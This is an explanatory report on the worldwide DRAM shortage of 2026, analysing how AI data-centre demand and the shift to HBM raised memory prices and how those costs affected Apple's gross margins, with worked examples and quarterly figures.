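# The February 2026 DRAM shortage: the warnings of Tim Cook, Elon Musk and other companies, and Tesla's TeraFab plan

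## What DRAM is and why it ran short by February 2026

The DRAM shortage of 2026 is a worldwide lack of dynamic random access memory, the chips that hold the data a phone, computer, car or server is working on. Prices climbed steeply in the second half of 2025, as technology companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought a growing share of the world's memory. By early 2026 makers of other electronics were paying far more for memory chips than a few months before, and some could not get all they wanted.

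Bloomberg's *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026), published on 16 February 2026, reported that Tesla, Apple and a dozen other large corporations had signalled since the start of the year that a lack of DRAM would constrain production. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, expected lower iPhone margins, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have to build its own memory plant. Cisco, Lenovo, Qualcomm, Arm, Dell and Xiaomi also warned about profits, prices or supply. Micron, an American DRAM maker that gains from the shortage, called the bottleneck "unprecedented".

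Mochizuki reported that one type of DRAM cost 75% more in January than in December. The report did not name the type, so the figure is hard to check, and most other figures for that month are lower.

### The chips and their makers

A DRAM chip stores each bit of data, a one or a zero, as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor with a single transistor to control it. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite it many times a second, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". The design is compact and cheap, so nearly every device uses it for working memory. SRAM, which sits on the processor, is faster, but it costs at least about 100 times as much per byte, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, so designers use little of it. NAND flash keeps its contents when the power is off, so a phone stores its photographs there and loads them into DRAM when the owner opens them. NAND also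 ran short in 2026.

Memory makers build these chips on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in factories called fabs. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, which a saw cuts apart into dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month, but customers need bits. The number of bits a fab produces depends on how many wafers it processes, how many bits fit on each wafer, and the yield. To sell more memory, a maker can therefore add factory space or move to a finer manufacturing process (a new "node") that fits more bits on each wafer.

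High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is DRAM stacked in layers. IEEE Spectrum's *How and When the Memory Chip Shortage Will End* (2026) describes a stack of up to 12 thinned DRAM dies, linked by vertical connections through the silicon and microscopic balls of solder. The stack sits on a base die that passes data between the memory and the processor. The whole assembly is about three quarters of a millimetre high and sits within a millimetre of the AI processor, with as many as 2,048 connections between them. The memory is placed this close because a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, needs terabytes of data every second, and the processor sits idle whenever it has to wait for data. This report calls all other DRAM, including the kinds used in phones, computers, cars and ordinary servers, conventional DRAM.

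Three companies dominate both kinds. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of the world's DRAM revenue, its South Korean rival SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, about 87% in total, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A second research firm, Counterpoint, reached nearly the same figures for the quarter and put China's CXMT fourth with 9%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A company with more expensive products has a larger share of revenue than of volume. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only the big three serve the US market.

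### Two kinds of price

Large buyers get their DRAM under contract. A laptop maker, for example, agrees on a price with a memory maker, usually for a quarter at a time. Chips also trade on a spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery. Spot prices can change daily, while contract prices follow later and in steps.

In late 2025, spot prices rose much more than contract prices. An industry veteran interviewed in Briefly's *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis* put the spot price at up to five times its September level. In the same article, an analyst at Citrini Research put the rise in contract prices at around 40% for the last quarter of the year. Some spot prices rose even more. Han and Hsiao's *DDR4 spot prices surge 18-fold in a year* tracks 16-gigabit DDR4, an older generation of memory, from the end of 2024 to December 2025. The contract price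 matters more for the companies in Bloomberg's report, because a company the size of Apple does not buy its memory on the spot market.

Contract prices then made their own jump. TrendForce had expected conventional DRAM to rise by 55 to 60% in the first quarter of 2026. In early February it raised that to 90 to 95%, and EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* carried its explanation that demand from AI and data centres had increased the suppliers' pricing power. Evertiq (2026) published the estimates by product on 2 February:

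| Contract price, change on the previous quarter | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM for PCs | +38 to 43% | +105 to 110% |
| DRAM for servers | +53 to 58% | +88 to 93% |
| DRAM for phones, newer type (LPDDR5X) | +43 to 48% | +88 to 93% |
| All conventional DRAM | +45 to 50% | +90 to 95% |
| All NAND flash | +33 to 38% | +55 to 60% |

A rise of 45 to 50% in one quarter followed by one of 90 to 95% in the next leaves the price at 2.75 to 2.9 times its starting level. A company that had budgeted for memory in the summer of 2025 therefore faced a bill nearly three times as high by the spring.

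The 75% rise that Bloomberg reported between December and January could well be right for a contract price, because much of a quarter's increase can arrive at once when new contracts begin. It looks high for a spot price. The hardware site 3DTested put January's monthly increases at 20 to 30% across DRAM products, and by February some prices had nearly stopped rising. The price of 16-gigabit DDR4, for example, rose by 0.26%, to $78.10, in a month interrupted by a long holiday. The 75% was probably a real increase for one product, but the market as a whole rose more slowly.

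### Three problems under one name

Economists define a shortage as a situation in which buyers want more at the current price than sellers will supply. On the spot market for memory, the price can rise until demand falls to match supply, at which point there is strictly no shortage, even though the price is very high. Under a contract, the price is fixed for months, so when demand exceeds supply, the maker has to decide how much each buyer gets. Press reports in 2026 called both situations shortages, and often used the word for a third situation unrelated to memory.

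In the simplest case, the buyer gets the chips but pays more for them. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) gives the example of a 64-gigabyte server module, whose contract price rose from $450 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to over $900 in the first quarter of 2026. Production continues, but the higher cost reduces the buyer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold. Suppose a phone sells for $500 and costs $300 to make, a gross margin of 40%. If the memory in it rises from $30 to $90 and the phone's price stays the same, the margin falls to 28%.

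Rationing is different, because a buyer who is willing to pay the contract price still does not get the full order. In December 2025, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told an analyst that in the medium term the company could meet only about 50% to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2025). A manufacturer in that position may have to build fewer machines, even if it makes a good profit on each one.

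Logic chips, the chips that compute, ran short during the pandemic. Ford, Volkswagen and other carmakers had to stop assembly lines because they lacked cheap, basic parts, many of them the small processors that run a car's windows and brakes. Logic chips are made with a different process from memory, and mostly by different companies, so more DRAM would not have helped those carmakers, and a new logic plant would not have helped a phone maker short of memory in 2026.

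In 2025 Micron decided to end Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory sticks to consumers for three decades. Large customers under contract could still negotiate with Micron's sales staff, but people who used to buy Crucial had to turn to the remaining sellers and pay what they asked. Kelt Reeves, who runs the custom PC maker Falcon Northwest, told Bloomberg that the news set off a "stampede" among buyers trying to secure stock, which drove prices to new highs in January. The average price of a Falcon Northwest computer had already risen by $1,500 over 2025, to about $8,000.

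### From glut to shortage

The shortage grew out of the preceding glut. DRAM has gone through booms and busts since its commercial introduction in the 1970s, and Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) of SemiAnalysis regard the cycle as inevitable. IEEE Spectrum, drawing on the storage analyst Thomas Coughlin, attributes it to the expense and time involved in building fabs. A new fab costs $15 billion or more, so makers hesitate to build one and may have the cash only in good years. Construction and start-up then take 18 months or longer. By then the surge in demand has often passed, and the extra chips flood the market.

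The last full cycle began during the pandemic, when large data-centre operators, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, stockpiled memory. In 2022 their expansion slowed and prices collapsed. By the first quarter of 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). Samsung and others cut production by half, an extreme step for factories that need to run at full capacity to recover their cost. Demand recovered from late 2023, but the collapse had made manufacturers cautious, and Coughlin found "little or no investment in new production capacity" in 2024 and most of 2025.

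Wafer capacity had gone down. Micron told investors in March 2024 that it would end its fiscal year with wafer capacity more than 10% below its 2022 peak, because it had been reusing equipment from old production lines for newer processes (transcript in MarketBeat, *Micron Technology Q2 2024 Earnings Report*, 2024). It believed its competitors were doing the same. Newer processes produce more bits per wafer, so total output in bits could still grow, but the factories had little spare capacity.

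Demand then grew far more than anyone had planned for. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet spent $217 billion in 2024 and about $360 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, and Bloomberg put their estimated 2026 spending at $650 billion. Much of that money buys AI processors, all of which come with HBM. Nvidia's B300, for instance, has eight HBM stacks of 12 DRAM dies each, or 96 dies per processor.

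### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM needs much more silicon than conventional DRAM for the same amount of memory. The figure widely repeated in the industry comes from Micron, which stated it most exactly on that call in March 2024: HBM3E, then the newest generation, uses about three times as many wafers as DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, to produce the same number of bits on the same node. Micron calls this the trade ratio. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) still gives a ratio of 3 to 1, due to increase with each new generation. In June 2026 a Micron executive put it at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026).

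The reasons lie in the construction. The vertical connections take up room on every die that could otherwise hold memory. Stacking also multiplies the chances of failure, since one bad die or one bad joint can spoil the whole tower. If each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of going on correctly, only about 89% of the finished stacks would work, and the other 11% would take many good dies with them. (The 99% is an invented number, to show the effect.)

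Micron gains if its customers believe that memory will stay scarce, so its ratio is worth checking against other figures. A summary of Micron's remarks to investors, posted on a Motley Fool forum as *Deutsche Bank Technology Conference*, puts HBM at 1.5% of the industry's bits in 2023 and an expected 6% in 2025. At 3 to 1, a product with 6% of the bits would need about 16% of the wafers. TrendForce put the actual share of wafers in 2025 at 19%, which suggests that the ratio is about right or, if anything, a little low.

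For most of this period, makers gave up three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM because HBM was more profitable. Micron expected HBM to raise its overall gross margin from the spring of 2024, and Mochizuki also describes HBM as more profitable "during normal times". The advantage was never as large as the price of an HBM stack suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates, in IEEE Spectrum's article, that HBM costs about three times as much as other memory. If that means three times as much per bit, the higher price only just makes up for using three times the silicon, and a wafer of HBM brings in about the same revenue as a wafer of DDR5 but needs more expensive packaging.

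A small rise in conventional DRAM prices would reverse such a balance, and by the end of 2025 they had risen a great deal. Counterpoint Research found that in the fourth quarter the margins on general-purpose DRAM passed those on HBM for the first time, with operating margins in the 60% range. HBM did earn more in the years when makers moved capacity to it, but the usual explanation that they prefer it for that reason was already out of date when Cook and Musk gave their warnings. The makers could not switch straight back, since they had commitments to supply HBM. By December 2025, Micron had settled price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply.

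### What the shift took from everyone else

TrendForce estimated that HBM would take 23% of DRAM wafers in 2026, up from 19% in 2025. That would reduce conventional DRAM's share from 81% to 77%. If total wafer output stayed flat, conventional DRAM would lose about 5% of its wafers. Total output would have to grow by 5.2% (81 ÷ 77 = 1.052) to keep conventional DRAM at its 2025 level.

Customers buy bits, though, and the number of bits on a wafer keeps rising. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. If a conventional wafer counts as one unit of memory and an HBM wafer as a third of a unit, output per 100 wafers falls from 81 + 6.3 = 87.3 units in 2025 to 77 + 7.7 = 84.7 in 2026. To raise total output by 20% instead, makers have to get about 24% more from a combination of extra wafers, denser chips and better yields. Conventional DRAM output then grows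 by about 18%, compared with 24% if HBM's share of wafers had stayed at 19%.

On these numbers, the move to HBM reduced growth in the rest of the market by about six percentage points, but the supply of conventional memory still rose. The estimate is rough because it mixes forecasts from two companies that may count differently, and it assumes a trade ratio of three although the newer HBM4 needs a higher one. Still, only a very large error would turn 18% growth into a fall. HBM alone therefore doesn't explain Bloomberg's description of electronics companies "fighting over a dwindling supply".

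The other cause is that data centres also buy enormous quantities of conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) links this demand to a shift from training AI models to running them for customers. Cloud companies began to order general-purpose servers as well as AI machines, and their "aggressive additional orders" for ordinary server memory pushed up contract prices. Counterpoint Research also names general-purpose server DRAM as the main driver of the price rise in early 2026. In VnExpress' *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold*, the market researcher IDC says makers are shifting from phone and PC memory to DDR5 for AI servers as well as HBM.

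Micron reported that its division selling memory for phones and PCs shipped fewer bits in the quarter to November 2025 than in the quarter before. The division's revenue still rose by 13%, and its gross margin rose by 17 percentage points to 54%.

According to Mochizuki, one NVL72, a cabinet-sized Nvidia system with 72 Blackwell processors and 13.4 terabytes of memory, uses as much memory as a thousand high-end smartphones or a few hundred powerful PCs. These estimates are about right. Micron reported that 59% of flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 gigabytes of DRAM. At that size, 13,400 gigabytes is enough for about 1,117 phones, or about 420 PCs with 32 gigabytes each.

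However, the comparison understates how much the machine takes from other buyers. The 13.4 terabytes works out at 186 gigabytes for each Blackwell, so it must be the HBM alone, and by Micron's ratio HBM uses about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity. The wafers used for one NVL72's HBM could have supplied memory for more than 3,000 phones, though this is approximate because phones use a low-power relative of DDR5. The 13.4 terabytes also excludes the conventional DRAM that serves the cabinet's ordinary processors. In Nvidia's next design, Vera Rubin, that comes to 1.5 terabytes for each processor socket, according to 凤凰网.

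### How a gap of 4% could nearly triple prices

GF Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated in early 2026 that DRAM supply fell 4% short of demand. That shortfall seems small given that contract prices nearly tripled in two quarters.

One reason is that neither makers nor buyers can adjust much in the short run. Memory production lines cost billions and already run at full capacity, so spot prices are extremely sensitive to any imbalance, as Uptime Institute's *Rising cost of traditional IT* (2026) explains. Makers cannot produce another 4% next month at any price, so the price must rise until buyers want 4% less.

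How far it must rise depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the new price is the old one multiplied by (demand ÷ supply)^(1/elasticity), and with supply at 96% of demand the results spread widely:

| Elasticity of demand | Price rise that closes a 4% gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
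| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 126% |

The price elasticity of demand for DRAM is probably low. A phone does not work without memory, and memory used to be a small part of its cost. Counterpoint estimated that DRAM made up about 10% of the cost of a cheap smartphone's parts in early 2025. At that share, doubling the DRAM price adds only 10% to the cost of the parts, and most phones are still worth making. Phone makers become more sensitive to the price as memory takes up more of the cost, and Counterpoint thought the share could soon reach 30%. Cloud companies are less sensitive than phone makers, since a data centre's expensive processors earn nothing without memory. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) noted in November that cloud companies were relatively flexible about cost, which forced buyers of memory for other uses to raise their offers to secure supply.

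Even so, low elasticity cannot easily explain the whole rise. For a 4% gap to nearly triple the price, the elasticity would have to be about 0.04, so doubling the price would cut purchases by less than 3%. Microsoft may be that insensitive to price for a quarter or two, but people shopping for laptops probably are not.

The gap was probably wider than 4%. Mochizuki points out that GF Securities' figure did not yet account for low inventories in some industries. Inventories normally absorb a mismatch like this one. A maker with 31 weeks of chips in stock can cover a 4% shortfall for years, but by November 2025, according to TrendForce, the makers' stocks were almost gone. Demand had also kept growing each quarter, so supply had to cover that growth as well as the existing shortfall. And an estimate made in February leaves out customers whom months of price increases had already driven away.

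Fear also contributed to the shortage. Buyers who expect memory to be more expensive or unavailable next quarter order more of it now. If every buyer tries to put aside an extra half week's supply during a 13-week quarter, orders for that quarter rise by nearly 4%, which is as large as the entire gap that GF Securities estimated. Counterpoint's MS Hwang reported signs of panic buying among carmakers in February, and the rush after Crucial's closure was panic buying on a smaller scale. Some of the unmet demand that Mehrotra described may also come from precautionary orders, since a customer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to ask for double.

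Sellers, by contrast, had an incentive to wait. Suh Young-hwan, who owns three computer shops in Seoul, told Bloomberg that it was wiser not to do business today because prices were almost certain to be higher tomorrow.

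## Tim Cook's warning about iPhone margins

Tim Cook gave his warning on 29 January 2026, during Apple's quarterly call with analysts. He said that memory prices had a minimal effect on Apple's gross margin in the December quarter and would have "a bit more" of an effect in the March quarter. Apple had already allowed for this in its forecast of a gross margin between 48% and 49%. Cook expected memory prices to keep rising significantly after March, and said Apple would look at a range of options.

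The forecast was no worse than the 48.2% gross margin that Apple had just reported, and it covered the whole company. Apple publishes separate gross margins for products and services, but none for the iPhone. Bloomberg's phrase "lower iPhone margins" is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since the iPhone brings in about half of Apple's revenue.

Bloomberg also counted Apple among the companies that expected a lack of DRAM to constrain production, but that description fits Apple only loosely. Apple could not make enough iPhones in January, but Cook blamed a lack of capacity on the advanced manufacturing processes used for the phone's main processor, which is a logic chip, not memory. At the time of Bloomberg's report, memory was raising Apple's costs, but the lack of processors was limiting its sales. Cook still blamed the same lack of capacity on the July call, which the technology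 writer Jason Snell (2026) transcribed in *One last time, this is Tim*. He called it "a demand forecast issue, to be candid", explaining that the iPhone and the Mac were selling much better than Apple had planned for and that the supply chain had less slack than usual.

### How a higher memory price reaches the margin

The direct effect of a DRAM price rise depends on how many gigabytes are in the device. If DRAM goes up by $5 a gigabyte, a phone with 12 gigabytes costs $60 more to make and a computer with 64 gigabytes costs $320 more. The effect on Apple's costs therefore depends on which devices its customers buy. In July Cook described customers running large AI models on clusters of Mac Studio desktops, which requires a lot of memory in each machine.

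Higher memory prices also take time to reach Apple's costs. A contract that fixes the price for a quarter or a year protects the buyer until it ends, and a device sold today may contain chips that Apple bought months ago. If the memory for a phone goes from $60 to $120, and half the phones sold in the next quarter still contain the old chips, the average cost that quarter is $90. It rises to $120 in the following quarter, once the old chips are used up, even if the market price has not moved since. Margins can therefore keep falling after memory prices level off. Cook told analysts in July that older inventory was still helping Apple, and that the benefit would shrink after September.

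To show the effect on one phone, this example assumes that Apple receives $1,000 for it and makes a gross margin of 40%, close to the 40.7% it reported for all its products in the December 2025 quarter. The phone therefore costs Apple $600. It has 12 gigabytes of DRAM, like most flagships. Counterpoint's price for a server module in late 2025 works out at about $7 a gigabyte, but phone memory is a different product and Apple is an unusually large buyer, so the example assumes $5 a gigabyte, or $60 per phone. The other $540 of cost stays the same throughout.

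| | Price | DRAM | Other costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000 | $60 | $540 | $400 | 40.0% |
| DRAM doubles, same price | $1,000 | $120 | $540 | $340 | 34.0% |
| DRAM doubles, price up $60 | $1,060 | $120 | $540 | $400 | 37.7% |
| DRAM doubles, price up $100 | $1,100 | $120 | $540 | $440 | 40.0% |

If Apple raises the price by exactly the extra $60, it makes the same profit on each phone, but its margin falls by more than two points because that profit is a smaller share of a higher price. To keep the margin at 40%, Apple has to raise the price by $100. A falling margin in a year of rising memory prices doesn't by itself show that Apple is earning less.

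Higher prices lose some buyers, but compared with holding the price at $1,000, the $60 increase still raises profit if unit sales fall by less than 15%, and the $100 increase does if they fall by less than about 23%. Those limits are fairly generous for price rises of 6% and 10%, though they ignore the subscriptions and App Store purchases that lost customers would have made. Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley asked Cook in July whether Apple was trying to protect profit in dollars or as a percentage. Cook replied that Apple weighs units, revenue and margin together and applies no formula.

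The example leaves out NAND flash, which had also become more expensive, so a general rise in memory prices would have a larger effect. Services soften the effect on Apple's overall margin, because a more expensive DRAM chip in a phone doesn't change the profit on an iCloud subscription. In the June 2026 quarter, Services made up 28% of Apple's revenue but 42% of its gross profit, because their margin was 75.6%, compared with 40.1% for products. If the margin on every Apple product fell by six points, as in the second row of the table, the company's overall margin would fall by about 4.3 points in a quarter like that one. It would fall by about 4.7 points in a December quarter, when people buy more phones and Services make up about a fifth of revenue.

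### From January's forecast to November's

Apple's gross margin in the March quarter was 49.3%, just above the top of its forecast and better than Cook's warning suggested. The margin on products alone fell from 40.7% to 38.7%, but the company's overall margin rose because Services made up a larger share of sales after the holidays. Much of the fall in product margin was probably seasonal too, since Apple has fewer sales in the spring over which to spread its fixed costs. The March result is therefore weak evidence either way about the effect of memory costs.

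On 30 April Cook gave a stronger warning, telling analysts to expect "significantly higher" memory costs in the June quarter. Apple had announced on 20 April, according to its *Company News*, that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Cook. Ternus took over on 1 September, and Cook became executive chairman.

Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads in June. In *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*, the software developer Michael Tsai (2026) links to his post about the increases, dated 25 June. Apple's quarter ended two days later, so the increases can have added very little to that quarter's revenue. On 30 July, on his last call as chief executive, Cook said Apple had raised prices "reluctantly" and compared the memory market to a "hundred-year flood". He said memory had cost significantly more in the June quarter, as he had predicted, and would cost more again in the September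 quarter.

In the results published that day, Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 50.1% for the June quarter, about two points of which came from tariff refunds. For the September quarter, Apple (2026) reported a margin of 47.9%, including about one point from refunds. Apple forecast a margin of 45% to 46% for the December quarter, with no refunds.

| Quarter | Gross margin | From tariff refunds | Without refunds |
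|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 48.2% | none | 48.2% |
| March 2026 | 49.3% | none | 49.3% |
| June 2026 | 50.1% | about 2 points | 48.1% |
| September 2026 | 47.9% | about 1 point | about 46.9% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 45 to 46% | none | 45 to 46% |

Apple's published margin was still rising in June, but without the refunds it had been falling since March. Herrera (2026), in *Apple outpaces sales expectations*, noted that the September margin was higher than the 47.2% of a year earlier, despite the memory prices. Without the refund, it was about 0.3 points lower.

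Ternus was blunter than Cook had been in January. On the 2 November call, he called the increases in memory prices unprecedented and expected "even higher memory costs" in the December quarter, with prices continuing to rise after that. AppleInsider's *Apple's earnings was all about unprecedented memory costs* (2026) reports that Ternus warned several times that Apple had only a few ways to limit the effect on consumers.

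Apple's margin forecasts have been a little cautious during the shortage. The March quarter's margin was above the forecast range. The June quarter's margin, excluding refunds, was at the midpoint of Apple's April forecast, and the September quarter's was near the top of the 47% to 48% range. A December quarter margin close to 46% is therefore somewhat more likely than one close to 45%.

### How much of the fall is due to memory

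In July, an analyst asked Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, how much of the decline in margin came from exchange rates and how much from the cost of components. Parekh said that memory explained more than 100% of both the fall from 49.3% in March to 48.1% in June and the further fall to 46.5% that Apple then expected for September (the midpoint of its forecast, without refunds). The share could exceed 100% because other factors partly offset the cost of memory. Apple was still using up older chips, other components had become cheaper, and customers were buying a more profitable mix of products. Exchange rates had very little effect on the margin, though they took about 2.5 points off the revenue growth that Apple expected for September.

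The 1.2-point fall in margin between the March and June quarters equals about $1.3 billion on June-quarter revenue of $109.4 billion. If Parekh is right, memory costs reduced the quarter's gross profit by at least that much more than they would have at the March quarter's rate. Only Apple knows its contract prices, so outsiders cannot check the claim closely. Apple also has some reason to blame memory, since investors forgive a worldwide price rise more easily than Apple's own mistakes. But contract prices had nearly tripled by the spring, so one would expect a large effect a few months later.

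The drop in margin forecast for December is harder to attribute. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) puts it down entirely to memory prices, but also quotes Parekh describing two other influences on the margin, both from Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant. Part of Siri AI runs on servers, and Apple will count their cost as a cost of services. Apple will also defer some of each device's revenue and recognise it over the device's life, because the buyer is paying for several years of Siri along with the hardware.

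Even a small deferral would lower the margin noticeably, because it removes revenue without removing any cost. Suppose Apple deferred $10 of the $1,000 phone in the example above. It would record $990 of revenue and $390 of gross profit, a margin of 39.4% instead of 40%. If it did the same for all its products, the company's margin would be about half a point lower in a December quarter. The $10 is hypothetical, and Parekh did not quantify the effect, but the example shows that accounting for Siri could explain a substantial part of the drop. Apple would also record some of the deferred revenue in later quarters, whereas it would not recover the money spent on higher memory costs.

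From 47.9% to 45.5%, the middle of the forecast, is a fall of 2.4 points. Without the September refund it is about 1.4 points, which is the better measure of how far Apple's business is expected to worsen in three months. It still understates the change, because the Christmas quarter is usually a good one for margins. A year earlier, Apple's gross margin had risen by a full point between September and December. Comparing December with December avoids the problem, and gives a fall of 2.7 points, from 48.2% to 45.5%. (Tariffs blur this comparison a little, since the refunds return money that had lowered Apple's margins when it paid the tariffs.)

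Apple's revenue in the December 2025 quarter was $143.8 billion. On that revenue, the 1.4 points of margin are worth about $2 billion and the 2.7 points about $3.9 billion. For comparison, Apple's net profit in the September quarter was $30.7 billion.

If Services have the same margin and share of revenue as a year earlier, the forecast overall margin of 45.5% implies a margin on products of about 37.3%, 3.4 points less than in December 2025. Apple would keep about $34 less of every $1,000 in device sales, even after its price rises and savings. In the single-phone example, the margin fell by six points when Apple held its price and by 2.3 points when it passed on the cost of the memory. The implied fall lies between the two, which is consistent with Snell's view that Apple is both charging more and accepting a lower margin.

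Apple's total gross profit may still grow. At a margin of 45.5%, Apple's revenue would have to rise 6%, to about $152 billion, to match the gross profit of the previous December quarter. Apple forecast its best sales quarter ever, according to *Apple Flags Holiday Margin Drop as Memory Pricing Turns Unprecedented* (Blake, 2026). Revenue had grown 12% in the September quarter, so 6% growth would be a marked slowdown.

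### What Apple could do about the cost

Apple absorbed a good part of the increase in memory costs, and could afford to. It held $147 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and a company with a margin near 50% can lose several points and remain very profitable. But Apple only postponed some of the cost. The older chips that limited the increase in June and September run out, and savings on other components can't offset memory costs indefinitely if memory prices keep rising.

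Apple's purchase obligations for manufacturing also rose by $33 billion in the September quarter, which Snell attributes to memory prices. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that Apple's manufacturing bill had climbed by $33 billion, which is misleading because a purchase obligation is a promise to buy parts later. It can grow because each chip costs more, because Apple has ordered more chips, or because Apple has promised to buy them further ahead. If Apple has signed longer contracts for memory, the increase could be good news, since the contracts would protect it against further price rises or at least secure the chips. Woodring had asked in July whether Apple wanted agreements lasting several years, but Cook's answer dealt only with the prices of Apple's products.

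The evidence on raising prices is mixed. Cook said in July that it was too early to tell how Mac and iPad buyers had responded. By November, one full quarter of sales data was available. Mac revenue grew 23.7% from a year earlier, after 29% in the June quarter, and iPad revenue fell 10.4%, after falling 6%. Both growth rates were about four or five points lower after the increases, but exchange rates alone were expected to reduce growth by 2.5 points, and Apple was short of processors for both products. When a company can't make enough computers to meet demand, a higher price mostly turns away people who would have had to wait anyway. The Mac's good quarter is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to the same prices if Apple could supply everyone.

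Apple then raised iPhone prices in some form. Snell wrote in November that Apple had raised prices "across the board", and The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026) attributed the September quarter's results to higher prices as well as early demand for the iPhone 18 Pro. It is difficult to say how much of the 17.5% growth in iPhone revenue came from prices, because Apple doesn't publish the number of phones it sells and it introduced a new kind of phone, the folding iPhone Duo, in the same season. Apple may have started with Macs and iPads in June because it normally sets iPhone prices when it introduces new models in September, when a rise is less conspicuous than a higher price for a phone already in the shops.

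In the last week of July, Apple also introduced Apple Upgrade, a monthly leasing plan run with the payments company Klarna and offered in its US stores. Cook presented it as a fairly affordable way to get a new device and did not connect it with memory. Still, customers notice a $100 price increase less when they pay monthly than when they pay all at once.

Putting less memory in its devices would reduce Apple's costs, but would suit the company badly. It was about to release Siri AI, which needs memory because it does part of its work on the device, and Cook told analysts that running requests there was a "competitive weapon". Apple was also promoting the Mac as a machine for running AI models locally. It could more plausibly keep the same amounts of memory and charge more for the versions with the most, or steer customers towards its more profitable models. Parekh mentioned a favourable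 mix of products in July, but neither he nor Cook spoke of smaller memory sizes.

Analysts asked most directly about finding another supplier. Amit Daryanani of Evercore cited reports that Apple wanted more flexibility in where it bought memory. Cook replied that having more than the three main suppliers would help with supply and perhaps with price, and that Apple was "evaluating all options". He named no one, but the obvious candidate is China's CXMT. His doubt about the price seems justified. A fourth supplier would give Apple more chips to choose from, but no maker has a reason to offer Apple a discount while all of them can sell everything they produce. A new supplier would help more if Apple could not get enough memory at any reasonable price.

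That may have begun to happen by the autumn. In November Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said the company still could not meet demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors, had opened new factory lines for the latest ones, and this was relieving pressure on the older lines. But Khan expected Macs and iPads to remain scarce through the holiday quarter, and Snell's account implies that memory was the reason. If so, Bloomberg's description of a company whose production is limited by DRAM fitted Apple better in November than in February.

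### Whether Apple gains from its rivals' trouble

Some investors see the shortage as an opportunity for Apple. A company with a 40% margin on a phone can lose six percentage points and carry on much as before, while one with a 10% margin has to raise its price or remove features at once. If the shortage hurts other phone and laptop makers more than Apple, some of their customers should move to Apple, and many will stay and pay for its services for years. Cook's answer about looking beyond "a 90-day clock" is consistent with accepting a lower margin now to gain those customers.

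Apple's sales fit this account. Revenue for the fiscal year to September 2026 reached a record $479 billion. Cook, citing IDC, said that both the iPhone and the Mac had gained global market share in the June quarter. Ternus said Apple sold a record number of Macs that fiscal year, so higher prices can't explain all of the Mac's growth. Parekh said that about half of the large purchases of Apple's new MacBook Neo by US educational institutions in the June quarter replaced Windows or ChromeOS laptops.

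It's less clear that memory caused any of this. Snell counts four consecutive quarters of roughly 20% growth in iPhone revenue, starting with the December 2025 quarter. Cook said memory had hardly affected Apple in that quarter, and most rivals had not yet felt the full increase in contract prices either. If rivals' memory problems were sending customers to Apple, growth should have picked up as memory became more expensive during 2026. Instead, it stayed at around 22% through June and then slowed to 17.5%. The popularity of the iPhone 17 is a simpler explanation for that pattern. The processor shortage makes the pattern harder to interpret, because Apple could not have sold many more phones even to customers who wanted to switch.

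Some people may also have bought early because they expected prices to go up. Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked about this in July, and Cook said it was not obvious in the data, since the iPhone had grown at about the same rate all year. That is reasonable evidence against early buying of iPhones, but weaker evidence about the Mac, whose 29% growth came in the quarter that ended just after the price rise.

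Apple's autumn results gave pessimists more evidence. A newsletter in *AI* by Michael Parekh (2026), who is not Apple's finance chief, points out that sales in China were more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates. Revenue from watches, headphones and other accessories fell by 7.9%. Services, which do most to protect Apple's margin from memory prices, grew by just under 10%, their slowest rate in three years. Apple forecast services growth of 8% to 9% for the December quarter, while analysts had expected 10.7%. Exchange rates account for some of the slowdown. Apple's shares fell by as much as 4% after the announcement, then recovered part of the loss.

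Shrivastava (2026), in *Apple postQ*, had already identified the two pressures in August, when an otherwise strong quarter came with a forecast of tighter supply and higher memory costs. Both limit what Apple can gain from its rivals. The processor shortage kept Apple from serving customers who might have switched, but it was easing by November. Higher memory costs make each new customer less profitable, and Ternus expected that problem to get worse.

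## Warnings from makers of phones, computers and consoles

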